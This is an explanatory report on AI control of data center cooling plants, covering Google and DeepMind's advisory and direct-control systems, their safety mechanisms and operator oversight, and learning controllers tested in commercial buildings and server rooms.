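# Autonomous AI control of data center cooling and facility operations

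## What does a data center cooling plant do, and who runs it?

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Servers run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so the cooling has to run constantly too. Many large facilities use a chiller plant, a system of chillers, cooling towers, pumps and pipes that chills water and releases heat outdoors.

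For a long time, on-site computers ran data center cooling plants by fixed rules, and operators adjusted the settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind that took over part of this work, directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centers while staff supervised. Other companies now sell similar systems. The plant's design determines what such software controls and what work people would have to do without it.

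### From the chip to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled server, small fans pull cool air over the hot chips and push it out of the back of the rack. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes how the heat then gets outdoors. Air handlers, large units with fans and coils of cold pipe, draw in the warm air, and its heat passes into the chilled water inside the coils. Pumps send that water to the chiller. The chiller moves the heat into a separate circuit, the condenser water loop, which runs to a cooling tower outside. Some of the water evaporates there and carries the heat into the atmosphere.

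A chiller works much like a very large refrigerator. Its refrigerant takes heat out of the chilled water, and a compressor squeezes the refrigerant (EPA, 2012, *Chilled Water Systems*). Squeezing makes the refrigerant hot enough to give up its heat to the condenser water, even though that water is warmer than the chilled water. The compressor uses a lot of electricity, which also becomes heat. According to the Department of Energy, the compressor contributes up to 20% of the heat the tower has to reject.

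In cool weather, a plant with the right heat exchanger can sometimes use the cooling tower to cool the chilled water directly while the chiller's compressor idles. Van Geet and Sickinger (2024) note in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* that many data centers in cool climates have no chillers.

Some servers give off too much heat for air to carry away economically. These are cooled by cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on the chips and have liquid flowing through channels inside. The liquid runs to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps, heat exchanger and controls that passes the heat to the building's water and keeps the server liquid at the right temperature and pressure. Cold plates rarely catch all the heat, so a liquid-cooled hall usually needs air handlers too. Denser racks overheat faster when cooling stops. Van Geet and Sickinger report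 that supercomputer racks drew 60 kilowatts each in 2013 and more recently passed 125. Most halls are far below that. In April and May 2026, the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and studies data centers, surveyed operators and found that only 24% had any rack at 30 kilowatts or above (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*).

The machines in a cooling plant affect one another. Running the tower fans faster makes the condenser water colder, which reduces the work the chiller's compressor has to do, but the fans then use more electricity. The main purpose of an AI cooling controller is to find the combination of settings that uses the least electricity overall, which changes with the weather and the computing load.

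### Two measures of efficiency

The industry usually measures energy efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A perfect score would be 1.0, with all the energy going to computing. A site that uses 15.2 million kilowatt-hours in a year, including 10 million for computing equipment, has a PUE of 15.2 ÷ 10 = 1.52. Donnellan and colleagues found the same average in 2026, while the respondents' largest sites averaged 1.45.

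PUE counts lighting and losses in the power equipment as overhead, along with cooling. It can mislead because server fans count as computing equipment. If an operator lets the hall run warmer and the fans speed up, the denominator grows, and PUE can improve even though the site saves little or no energy. Donnellan and colleagues recommend using PUE to follow one site over time and advise against using it to compare a few different sites.

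Cooling engineers prefer to measure efficiency in kilowatts per ton, the electric power a cooling system draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. A ton here is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kilowatts. A plant that draws 600 kilowatts to deliver 1,000 tons runs at 0.6 kilowatts per ton. It can remove about 3,500 kilowatts of heat with 600 kilowatts of electricity because a chiller moves heat rather than making it. Van Geet and Sickinger rate 1.1 kilowatts per ton as standard, 0.8 as good and 0.6 as better.

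If all of those 3,500 kilowatts came from computing equipment, cooling at 0.6 kilowatts per ton would add about 0.17 to the site's PUE, and cooling at 1.1 would add about 0.31. The same saving is therefore a much larger percentage of cooling energy than of the site's total electricity use, so it matters which percentage a company quotes.

### Layers of control

At the lowest level of control, each machine has its own controller, which keeps a value such as water temperature at a target called the setpoint. In an example from *BESTOpt* (2026), a framework for modeling building controls, one controller manages a fan's airflow and another a pump's water flow, both following targets from a higher level. The standard method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which measures the gap between the target and the actual value and corrects according to the gap's size, duration and rate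 of change. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) write in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that PID is the most widely adopted type of controller in industry because it is simple, cheap and robust.

The building management system (BMS) sits above the equipment controllers. It consists of on-site computers and controllers that read the sensors and operate the cooling and other building equipment. The BMS follows a sequence of operations, which is a set of fixed rules for when equipment starts and stops and which setpoints it gets. A rule might start another chiller once the running ones have been near full capacity for fifteen minutes. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that the rules tend to waste energy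 because the number of possible setpoint combinations is enormous, the best one depends on weather and load, and the plant changes as it ages.

The top layer is supervisory control, which chooses the setpoints that the BMS and the equipment controllers carry out. It may control very few variables. The supervisory controller at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, sets only the total flow of cooling water and its supply temperature, according to *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026). The AI that Luo and colleagues tested on the chiller plants of two commercial buildings controlled twelve variables, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands, and chose new values every five minutes.

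The AI systems that matter for data centers normally sit in the supervisory layer, although Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe designs in which a learning program tunes or replaces a PID controller. Roth (2026), in *Data Center Operations and Intelligence Platforms*, describes the commercial vendors EkkoSense, Lucend and Phaidra as selling analytics and control that run on top of the customer's existing BMS. This placement has safety benefits. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the BMS checked each AI action and could alter it before it reached the equipment. The BMS and the equipment controllers also remain in place if the AI fails or is removed.

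### Spare equipment

Operators describe spare capacity relative to N, the number of units needed to carry the full load. If a site needs four chillers on its hottest day, N is four. An N+1 design has five, so any one can fail or be shut down for maintenance. A 2N design has eight, arranged as two complete sets of four, so it can lose an entire set.

A site can lose its spare capacity without any equipment failing, because demand grows. Heslin (2019), in *How planning reduces the impact of outages*, explains that an N+1 group of the battery-backed units that protect a site's power should keep working after losing one unit, but will drop computing load if the remaining units then face more than 100% of their capacity. The same applies to chillers. If the site above grows until it needs all five of its chillers, it has no spare, even if all five work perfectly.

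A pump's power use falls much faster than its speed, so several pumps running slowly can move the same water with less electricity than a few running fast. Van Geet and Sickinger therefore advise operators to run their redundant pumps at low speed with the others, rather than leaving some idle. Similarly, Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators learned from their AI system to spread the cooling load across more equipment.

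This kind of redundancy does not protect against a fault in shared controls. If one bad command stops all five chillers, the spare does not help, and the outcome depends on the people running the plant.

### The people who run the plant

Job titles in this trade are inconsistent. Amazon uses both "technicians" and "shift engineers" in a single advertisement for what appears to be the same job. The work itself divides more clearly than the titles do.

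Shift technicians are on site around the clock. T5 Data Centers, an operating company, has them walk the facility at the start of each shift and escort outside contractors. Another advertisement, AbilityLinks' *Data Center Engineering Operations Technician*, lists rotating 12-hour shifts, monitoring alarms from the power and cooling systems, minor maintenance and vendor coordination. When a machine fails, the technician is normally the first person to reach it, confirms that the alarm is real, checks whether the spare unit has started, and calls for help.

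Facility engineers know the plant in more depth. At Equinix, which rents data center space to other companies, a critical facilities engineer operates, maintains and repairs the cooling, power, plumbing and fire systems. The Data Center Coalition's career guide, *Data Center Engineer*, also lists troubleshooting complex electrical, mechanical and control systems. On a quiet day, the engineer does planned maintenance and updates site records. When something fails, the engineer works out the cause and decides which equipment to run, and at night may have to do so by telephone.

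Contractors, often from the firm that made the chiller or the controls, do scheduled service and repairs beyond the site team's skill. In its *Management and Operations Guideline*, the Uptime Institute tells operators to have formal contracts that specify the scope of work, the call-in process, the contractor's qualifications and the response time. In an emergency, the response time matters most, because the hall can overheat before a contractor who is two hours away arrives to repair the chiller.

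Remote monitoring staff watch alarms and trends from an operations center, sometimes for many sites at once. When an alarm comes in, they call the people on site. If they have permission, they can also change a setpoint over the network, but they cannot do physical work such as opening a stuck valve. Some employers separate monitoring completely from equipment maintenance. For example, a posting on Hiring Our Heroes, a US job site, is for a technician who maintains cooling equipment with "no remote system monitoring or facility rounds". This split may suit normal operation, but during a failure the people who have followed the plant's behavior all day are not on site with the technicians who can repair it.

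How many of these people a site must have, and whether it can run with none, is partly a matter of rules and contracts.

### Written procedures

Facility teams work from three kinds of document. Practitioners disagree about the exact definitions, as they did at a roundtable the Uptime Institute summarized in *Procedures You Can Rely On*. The definitions here follow Rimer's *How to Develop Robust Emergency Operating Procedures*.

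A standard operating procedure describes how the department does routine work, such as creating and tracking a work order. A maintenance operating procedure (MOP) gives detailed steps for safely taking a piece of equipment out of service and bringing it back. Many operators also use MOP for "method of procedure", which covers any step-by-step change to critical equipment, such as switching a breaker or closing a valve. Rimer recommends a column listing the expected result of each step, so that a technician can tell a normal alarm from a sign of another problem.

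An emergency operating procedure (EOP) is a short checklist for responding to a specified failure. Weinschenk (2025), in *AI-generated operating procedures carry a safety risk*, explains that EOPs are short because people in an emergency have trouble holding long instructions in mind and make more errors when steps are complicated. Heslin says a site usually needs between 20 and 40 EOPs, covering events such as chiller failure, pump failure and loss of chilled water. EOPs are meant to stabilize the site before repairs begin. For a faulty air handler, the first steps are to isolate the unit, verify that the redundant systems are working and notify the right people. Heslin also lists the loss of mechanical controls and notes that it requires manual operation.

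### Four modes of control

Suppose the afternoon turns cool and the AI calculates that running the chilled water at 57°F (14°C) instead of 55°F (13°C) would reduce the plant's electricity use. The mode determines what happens next.

In advisory mode, the AI recommends 57°F and a person decides whether to apply it. In direct control, the AI sends the new setpoint to the BMS, which runs its own checks and then applies it without a person's approval. People still supervise, and Gamble and Gao write that operators at Google can leave AI control whenever they choose.

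Local fallback is the return of control from the AI to rules that run on site. An operator may trigger it, or it may happen automatically, for example when the connection to the AI drops. The BMS goes back to its sequence of operations, which might return the water temperature to 55°F. The plant becomes less efficient, but nobody has to adjust the chillers by hand.

In a manual takeover, staff run the plant themselves because automatic control has failed or someone has switched it off. They have to decide how many chillers the load needs, start them in the right order from each chiller's own panel, set the pumps and valves, and watch the temperatures. The controller inside each chiller may still hold its setpoint, but no automatic system coordinates the machines.

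| Mode | What chooses the settings | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory mode | The AI proposes, a person decides | Review and apply each change |
| Direct control | The AI, within limits | Supervise, and switch the AI off if necessary |
| Local fallback | The fixed rules in the BMS | Check that the handover worked |
| Manual takeover | The staff | Run the equipment themselves |

Local fallback and manual takeover are easy to confuse because a company can describe either one as humans being able to "take back control". An operator who presses a button to leave AI mode hands the plant to another automatic system. A site could do this every week for years without anyone on staff ever having run the chillers by hand.

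## How did Google go from AI advice to direct AI control of its cooling?

Google's AI cooling control began as one engineer's side project. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centers, wrote in *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014) that Jim Gao, an engineer on the data center team, taught himself machine learning in the time Google set aside for work outside an employee's normal job. The sites already recorded computing load, outdoor temperature and equipment settings, and Google calculated PUE every 30 seconds. Gao used such records to train a neural network, a program that learns a mathematical relationship from examples, to predict a site's PUE.

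### A model that predicts PUE

Gao's *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* lists all 19 of the network's inputs, including the computing load, the weather, the number of chillers, towers and pumps running, and the water temperature setpoints. Five layers of 50 small calculating units each turned these inputs into a predicted PUE. Gao trained the network on 70% of about two years of five-minute readings and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

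On the test data, the predictions were off by an average of 0.004, or about 0.4% at a PUE of 1.1. That error is small relative to total energy use, but it is about 4% of the overhead, the 0.1 above 1.0 that better cooling could help reduce. Gao also shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test sets, so many test readings came from within minutes of a training reading. A new season or an unfamiliar combination of equipment would be harder to predict, and Gao warned that accuracy may fall where data are scarce.

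Staff used this model to simulate changes before making them in the plant, but it did not control any equipment. It predicted that raising two water temperature setpoints by 3°F (1.7°C) would lower PUE by about 0.005. Over three weeks of operation, PUE fell as predicted when the cooling towers worked alone, but not when the chillers were also running. In another case, a site had to move about 40% of its server traffic elsewhere for several days during electrical work. The team used simulations and its own knowledge of the plant to find settings that lowered PUE by about 0.02.

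### Recommendations that staff carried out

By 2016 DeepMind researchers had joined the work, and the software was recommending settings to operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three ensembles, or groups of neural networks trained on the same task. One predicted the average future PUE. The other two predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommendation would break an operating constraint.

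Google tested the system at a live data center by turning the recommendations on and off. On the day Evans and Gao chose to show, PUE dropped sharply when the recommendations were on and rose again as soon as they were turned off. They report a 40% reduction in cooling energy, but they also describe it as "up to" 40%. They don't name the site or say how many days they tested.

The 40% reduction applies to cooling energy alone. It lowered the site's total overhead, which also includes electrical losses, by 15%. Google's average PUE in 2013 was 1.12. At a site with that PUE, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save roughly 1.6% of the site's total electricity. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the result as a 15% reduction in PUE itself, which would take 1.12 down to 0.95, below the minimum possible value of 1.

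### Why Google removed the manual step

According to Gamble and Gao, operators told Google that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the company could get similar savings without the manual work. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, told the press that automation allowed finer, more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. The system Google built in response chooses settings every five minutes, far more often than operators on a shift could sensibly review by hand.

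In each cycle, the site sends a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors to the AI in Google's cloud. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discards combinations that would break a constraint and picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends those settings back to the site, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them.

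Gamble and Gao do not name the system's learning method, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Luo and colleagues, several from DeepMind and Google, say their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centers.

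### The eight safety mechanisms

Google announced direct control in August 2018 and listed eight safety mechanisms. Gamble and Gao describe most of them in one line each and give no failure rates, so readers largely have to infer from the design what each one doesn't cover.

Before sending any command from the cloud, the AI calculates its confidence in each possible action and eliminates those with low confidence. This guards against unreliable predictions, for instance in weather the networks have little data on, but it does not catch mistakes made with high confidence. If a temperature sensor has always read two degrees low, the networks may predict its readings very well and still let the hall run two degrees warmer than intended.

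Two-layer verification checks the chosen action in the cloud, against constraints that the operators defined, and again at the site. The second check may catch a software bug or corrupted message that gets past the first. However, it does not help if both checks are missing the same constraint. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers had great difficulty listing every constraint in advance, although they could easily recognize a violation in a particular situation.

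Constant communication between the cloud and the site guards against the AI using old readings or the plant waiting for commands that never arrive. A working connection can still carry bad data, such as when a stuck sensor keeps sending the same temperature. Gamble and Gao do not say how long the connection can be down before the site stops relying on the AI.

An action that is safe when the AI sends it can become unsafe two minutes later if a pump fails. Continuous monitoring is meant to detect constraint violations whenever they occur. But it depends on the sensors and the list of constraints, and it may detect a problem only after the temperature has started to rise.

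If the AI violates a constraint, automatic failover puts the system into a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao do not define. Failover deals with bad commands, but it does not repair a broken pump if that caused the violation.

During a failover, setpoints could jump and many machines could change speed at once, which is hard on equipment. Smooth transfer prevents this by making the change gradual, but that takes time, and there may not be much if a hall is already overheating.

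The site also keeps its conventional rules and heuristics as a backup, so it can run without the AI or the cloud. When the backup takes over, the plant may be in a state those rules would never have produced, such as one with unusually cold water. The backup also depends on the same sensors and on-site controls as the AI.

Finally, operators can override the AI's actions and leave AI mode at any time. This lets them respond to problems that no sensor measures, such as a small leak that a technician finds on a round. It only works if someone notices the problem and realizes that the AI should be switched off.

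Together, these mechanisms give reasonable protection against a faulty AI, a lost connection or a rough handover. But none of them would coordinate the plant if the on-site control system failed. Operators would then have to take over manually, which Gamble and Gao do not discuss.

### A narrower operating range

When Google moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control, it restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting that this might reduce the savings. Operators had been able to reject a strange recommendation before it reached a machine, and direct control removed that check.

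If the most efficient water temperature one afternoon is 60°F (16°C) but the permitted range ends at 57°F (14°C), the AI has to stop at 57°F and give up the rest of the saving. Gamble and Gao expected Google to widen the range as the technology matured.

### Why 30% and 40% are not comparable

The graph in the 2018 announcement starts in September 2017, so direct control had been running for most of a year before Google made it public. At launch, the plants used 12% less energy per ton of cooling than their historical baseline. Nine months later, they used about 30% less. A 30% improvement would take a plant from 0.6 kilowatts per ton to 0.42.

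It is tempting to conclude that direct control saved ten percentage points less than advice did. The two results come from very different comparisons:

| | Advisory system, 2016 | Direct control, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 40% less cooling energy | About 30% less energy per ton of cooling |
| Baseline | The same site with recommendations off | Performance before AI control |
| Sites | One live data center | Several data centers, number not given |
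| Period shown | One typical day | About nine months |
| Operating range | Wider | Narrower |

Switching a system on and off within a day keeps the equipment the same and limits changes in weather and load, but it shows little about how the system performs over a year. A historical baseline allows a longer comparison, but the measured savings can include improvements the AI did not cause. For example, Luo and colleagues note that a chiller becomes more efficient as soon as someone cleans its heat exchanger. Gamble and Gao do not say whether they corrected for maintenance, weather or load.

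The rise from 12% to 30% is also hard to interpret. Gamble and Gao attribute it to data, and the number of training examples did grow from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. But when Luo and colleagues saw savings grow in their own test, they suggested three possible causes: a better model, software fixes made during the test, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Google's graph also plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which makes it hard to tell how well the AI performed in any particular month.

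### What the operators learned

Fuenffinger was surprised that the AI took advantage of winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he said in the announcement.

Gamble and Gao do not specify which water became colder or which machines used less power. Luo and colleagues observed a likely mechanism in their own experiments, where their AI sometimes ran the cooling towers harder to make colder condenser water. The chillers then saved more electricity than the extra tower work used. Gao's 2014 test had instead found savings from warmer water when the towers were working without chillers.

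Operators also learned from the advisory system to spread the cooling load across more equipment, which saves power in tower fans as it does in pumps. According to Gao's paper, a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. If two towers share the work of one and each fan runs at half speed, each uses one-eighth of the original power, for a total of one-quarter. At that stage, operators were still reviewing and applying the changes themselves, but under direct control they could get the same saving without knowing why it worked.

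### A separate experiment on the server floor

Another Google team tested a different controller on the fans and water valves of the air handlers beside the servers. Lazic, Lu and colleagues published the results in 2018 in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*. Each air handler already had its own PID controller, but because these worked independently, some units could end up doing very little while others ran at full capacity.

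The new controller set all the air handlers together. It first spent three hours making small random changes to fan speeds and valve positions, within a safe range based on past operation. It used the results to learn a simple linear model of how each change affected nearby temperatures and air pressures. It then used a method called model-predictive control, in which it planned a series of actions with the model every 30 seconds, carried out only the first, and planned again with new readings.

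Three hours of deliberate exploration was more useful than a week of ordinary operating records, even though the records contained 56 times as much data. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about the effects of changing the settings.

Lazic and colleagues compared one day of the new controller with a week of the old ones, using only periods when conditions were close to target. Fan power and water cost 6% less with the new controller when both pursued the same temperature target, and 9.3% less when the new controller directly regulated the air reaching the servers. The team estimated that the new controller could save about 9% of server-floor cooling costs, but acknowledged that a precise figure would need longer tests.

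By its own cost score, the controller did about 31% better than the old controllers when the servers were busy and the incoming water was relatively warm, but about 12% worse when the load was low and the water cool. Averaged over all conditions, the score improved by 17.9%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) cites 17.9% as the cost reduction at Google's data centers, but the score only approximates actual costs, and the measured savings in dollars were much smaller.

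The experiment does not show which of Google's approaches is better. In NIPS's reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system or a discussion of why that was impossible. The published paper describes the two systems as complementary, since DeepMind's work concerned the water plant, but it does not test them together. The 9% and the 30% cannot be added because they are percentages of different costs.

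### What Google has disclosed since

When Google announced direct control, the trade journal Electronics Cooling noted in *DCIM and DeepMind take 2* (2018) that much of the company's data remained unpublished. Recent Google documents add little. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google's data center efficiency and choice of cooling systems but doesn't mention AI control of cooling. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a current Google web page that gives the fleet's average PUE for 2025 as 1.09, doesn't mention it either.

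Google's average PUE fell from 1.12 in 2013 to 1.09 in 2025, a 25% cut in overhead relative to computing energy. The average can't show how much the AI contributed, because Google also built new data centers and changed its equipment during those years. If every site had cut its overhead by 15%, as in the 2016 test, that would account for more than half of the fall.

The 2018 announcement says only that "multiple" data centers were involved. Neither it nor the two recent documents disclose what share of the fleet has used direct control, and the recent ones do not confirm that the system is still running or that Google ever widened its operating range. No public data has turned up on how often operators have switched from AI mode to the on-site rules, how often the system has failed over automatically, or what happened to temperatures afterward.

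## How does a learning controller choose settings and stay within safety limits?

Luo and colleagues give the most detailed public account of an AI cooling controller. They describe their algorithm, BCOOLER, as similar to the one in Google's data centers. They tried it in two commercial buildings, where cooling demand changes with occupancy and is less stable than in a Google data center.

Once a day, the algorithm retrains a group of neural networks to predict how the plant will respond to different settings. Every five minutes, it uses their predictions to search for the settings that need the least energy without breaking a constraint.

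### What the networks predict

Each network takes in 62 numbers. Fifty are sensor readings, such as temperatures, water flow and whether a machine is on. The other twelve are the actions under consideration, including each chiller's water temperature setpoint, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers running. The network then predicts the plant's energy use and the values of 24 measurements that have limits.

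The network learns to predict the average power over the next 15 minutes. For a measurement with an upper limit, it learns to predict the highest reading in that period, because a brief violation might not show up in an average. For a measurement with a lower limit, it predicts the lowest reading.

The training examples come from the plant's own records. Each one combines the sensor readings and settings at one moment with what happened over the next 15 minutes. The plant produces one example every five minutes, so a month yields only about 10,000.

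With so little data, a single network could be badly wrong with no sign of the error. Luo and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of ten networks with the same structure, each with different random starting values and the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the records and to differ for rare ones. The average of the ten predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the average, is its estimate of uncertainty.

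### Networks that ignored the settings

Early versions of the networks could predict energy use but were little help in choosing settings. The plant had followed a fixed sequence of operations, so many settings never varied in the historical data. A network could predict energy use well from the weather and cooling load alone, so it learned to ignore the settings. If the team changed the number of chillers in the input from two to one, the prediction stayed the same.

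Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing the networks on relationships they already knew. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with the known one. They collected a few dozen such relationships, and a new model's combined score on them became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

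To make the networks' predictions depend more on the settings, the team cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50, removing many that could mask a setting's effect. They accepted that this sometimes increased overall prediction error. They also trained only on data from periods when the AI was in control, even though the fixed rules had produced about ten times as much. Lazic and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with the records from Google's server floor.

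The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely connecting prediction accuracy to the energy a controller saves. Luo and colleagues' early networks illustrate why this connection matters.

### From 100,000 candidates to one action

Every five minutes, the software generates possible combinations of the twelve actions. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there would be about 10 million combinations. The software reduces this number with 59 constraints on the actions themselves, such as a maximum chiller setpoint, and keeps at most about 100,000 candidates, which it has about a minute to score. Most candidates are close to the current settings, which allows fine adjustment, and a few are further away.

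The ensemble then predicts the outcome of every candidate. For a measurement with an upper limit u, a candidate survives only if

predicted mean + α × standard deviation ≤ u

The number α sets how cautious the controller is. Luo and colleagues used α = 1, which adds one standard deviation as a safety margin. Among the survivors, the software normally chooses the candidate with the lowest value of

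predicted energy use + α × standard deviation

Suppose a server room has a temperature limit of 26.0°C (79°F) and the software is considering three candidates. The figures here are invented:

| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Temperature with margin | Power with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 ± 5 kW | 25.6 ± 0.8°C | 26.4°C | Not considered |
| B | 430 ± 8 kW | 24.5 ± 0.3°C | 24.8°C | 438 kW |
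| C | 425 ± 20 kW | 24.0 ± 0.4°C | 24.4°C | 445 kW |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit. But the networks' temperature predictions for A vary so much that adding the uncertainty margin raises the figure to 26.4°C, which is over the limit, so the filter removes A. C has a lower predicted power than B, but its prediction is much less certain. With the penalty for uncertainty included, B's total is 438 and C's is 445, so the controller chooses B.

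The result depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, A's temperature with margin would be exactly 26.0°C, so A would meet the limit and be the clear choice. A more cautious controller saves less but stays further from the limit.

The margin doesn't give a precise probability of breaking the limit. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution and the standard deviation measured them correctly, a candidate at the edge of the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time. The actual rate could be higher, because the ensemble's standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree with one another, which may be very different from how wrong they are.

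### Exploration

A controller that always chose the safest-looking option would keep collecting data about the same few settings. To avoid this, BCOOLER explores 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day. When exploring, it still considers only candidates that passed the filter, but it favors those with more uncertain predictions by subtracting the standard deviation from the predicted energy use instead of adding it.

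In the example, B's score becomes 430 − 8 = 422 and C's becomes 425 − 20 = 405, so C now has the better score. The software picks between them at random, but lower scores are more likely to be chosen. Each option's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of −β times its score, where β controls how strongly the software favors lower scores. With Luo and colleagues' value of 0.01 and scores in kilowatts, C would have a 54% chance and B 46%. If the software tries C and it uses 425 kilowatts as predicted, the networks' predictions for similar settings will be more certain after the next day's training.

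Some of these exploratory trials waste energy, and all of them happen in a working plant, where the only protection from a bad setting is the temperature filter and any checks the BMS runs.

### Why predicted limits cannot be guaranteed

The software can guarantee a constraint on an action. If a chiller's setpoint must not exceed 42°F (6°C), the software never sends a higher one. It can't guarantee a limit on a measurement in the same way, because the weather may change or a pump may slow down after the setpoint is sent, or the networks' predictions may be wrong. The filter that Luo and colleagues designed can guarantee that measurements stay within their limits only if the predictions are correct.

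Some effects also last longer than the networks can predict. One constraint prohibited switching a chiller on and off more than once every two hours. Before stopping a chiller, the controller would have to predict whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours, but its predictions covered only 15 minutes. So the team used separate hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run.

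In the trials, the AI satisfied the limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the fixed rules. The team had made some limits so tight that both controllers violated them. Such violations may be acceptable in a shopping center, where a small one means a slightly warm shop. But according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), production data centers tolerate no safety violations.

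### Two trials in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues ran the trials with Trane, a provider of building management systems. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Compared with the fixed rules, AI control reduced energy use by about 9% at the university and about 13% at the complex.

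Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's sequence of operations, so both ran under similar weather and demand. The analysis compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. It also left out the first two hours after each change of controller, when the plant was still responding to the previous one. Leaving out those hours makes the energy comparison fairer, but the savings figures don't measure how well the plant ran just after a handover.

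The baseline was also stronger than usual because Trane had tuned the fixed rules while preparing the sites for AI, so Luo and colleagues expect higher savings at an average plant. However, the AI saved least when the weather was hot and the load was high, because machines running near full capacity leave the controller few options. A busy data center may run near capacity for much of the summer.

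At times, the constraints conflicted and no candidate satisfied them all, so control went back to the fixed rules. The constraints also blocked the AI from doing things the fixed rules did routinely, so the team had to work through these cases with Trane and relax some of the limits. Sensor data had gaps, sudden jumps, frozen readings and mismatched units. The software filled short gaps with recent readings, but the team discovered some faults only by watching the AI closely or after the site had shut it out. After a shutout, someone at Trane had to flip a switch to let the AI back in.

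The controller ran from minute to minute without staff approval, but over weeks it depended on engineers who understood both the software and the plant. Luo and colleagues could not measure which of their fixes had helped most, because testing each one separately would have taken far longer than the trials lasted.

### Planning with a simpler model

BCOOLER chooses a single set of actions and predicts what will follow. Model-predictive control, which Lazic and colleagues used on Google's air handlers, plans several steps ahead, so it is well suited to problems where a good action now depends on what the controller will do a few minutes later.

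Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning partly because they thought model-predictive control required a detailed physics-based model of each building. Lazic and colleagues used model-predictive control without one, by learning a simple linear model from a few hours of data. Zhan and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that simple models cannot capture complicated patterns of heat and airflow. A linear model may work well for small adjustments to fans and valves around normal conditions, but it would have trouble with a chiller plant, where starting one more machine can change the behavior of all the others.

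### Learning only from past records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller entirely on historical data, so it does not have to experiment in the live plant. Zhan and colleagues used it to control the air-cooling units in two server rooms at a large commercial data center in China. The training data covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other.

The controller sets a fan speed and a water valve position for each unit, or 22 settings in a room with 11 units. Training produces a policy, a network that turns sensor readings directly into settings, whereas BCOOLER searches through candidates. Training rewards settings with good expected results but penalizes those that differ too much from what the old controllers did in similar situations. This discourages the policy from choosing settings whose effects cannot be learned from the data.

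Two further features of the room model help it learn from limited data. It links each sensor to its neighbors and to nearby cooling units, so it does not have to learn the layout from the data. It is also trained to predict both forward and backward in time, with a penalty when the two predictions are inconsistent.

Zhan and colleagues handle temperature limits very differently from Luo and colleagues, by including in the reward a penalty for each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, where servers draw in air. For a limit of 25°C (77°F), the penalty before weighting is ln(1 + e^(T − 25)), where T is the temperature. That is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. The penalty gives the controller a reason to stay well below the limit, but it doesn't forbid any temperature, so a large enough saving in fan power could outweigh it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not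 ensure safety in some special conditions.

The operator first let the controller run only four units per room, then six, and eventually all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, it cut the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21%, with no temperature violations. The percentage is large because the units use little power. In one room they drew about 25 kilowatts, compared with 550 for the servers. The best results equal roughly 1% of the servers' electricity.

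The comparison was less rigorous than the one by Luo and colleagues. The runs with all units took place in late October and November and lasted one day in one room and just over two days in the other. The baseline came from two days in May. A more balanced test ran the new controller for two weeks in June and the old one for the following two weeks in July. The new controller was again more efficient, but this test covered only four units. The new controller also tended to open the water valves further, which could have shifted some of the work to the chiller plant. Zhan and colleagues saw no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature, but that check did not include the chillers' electricity use.

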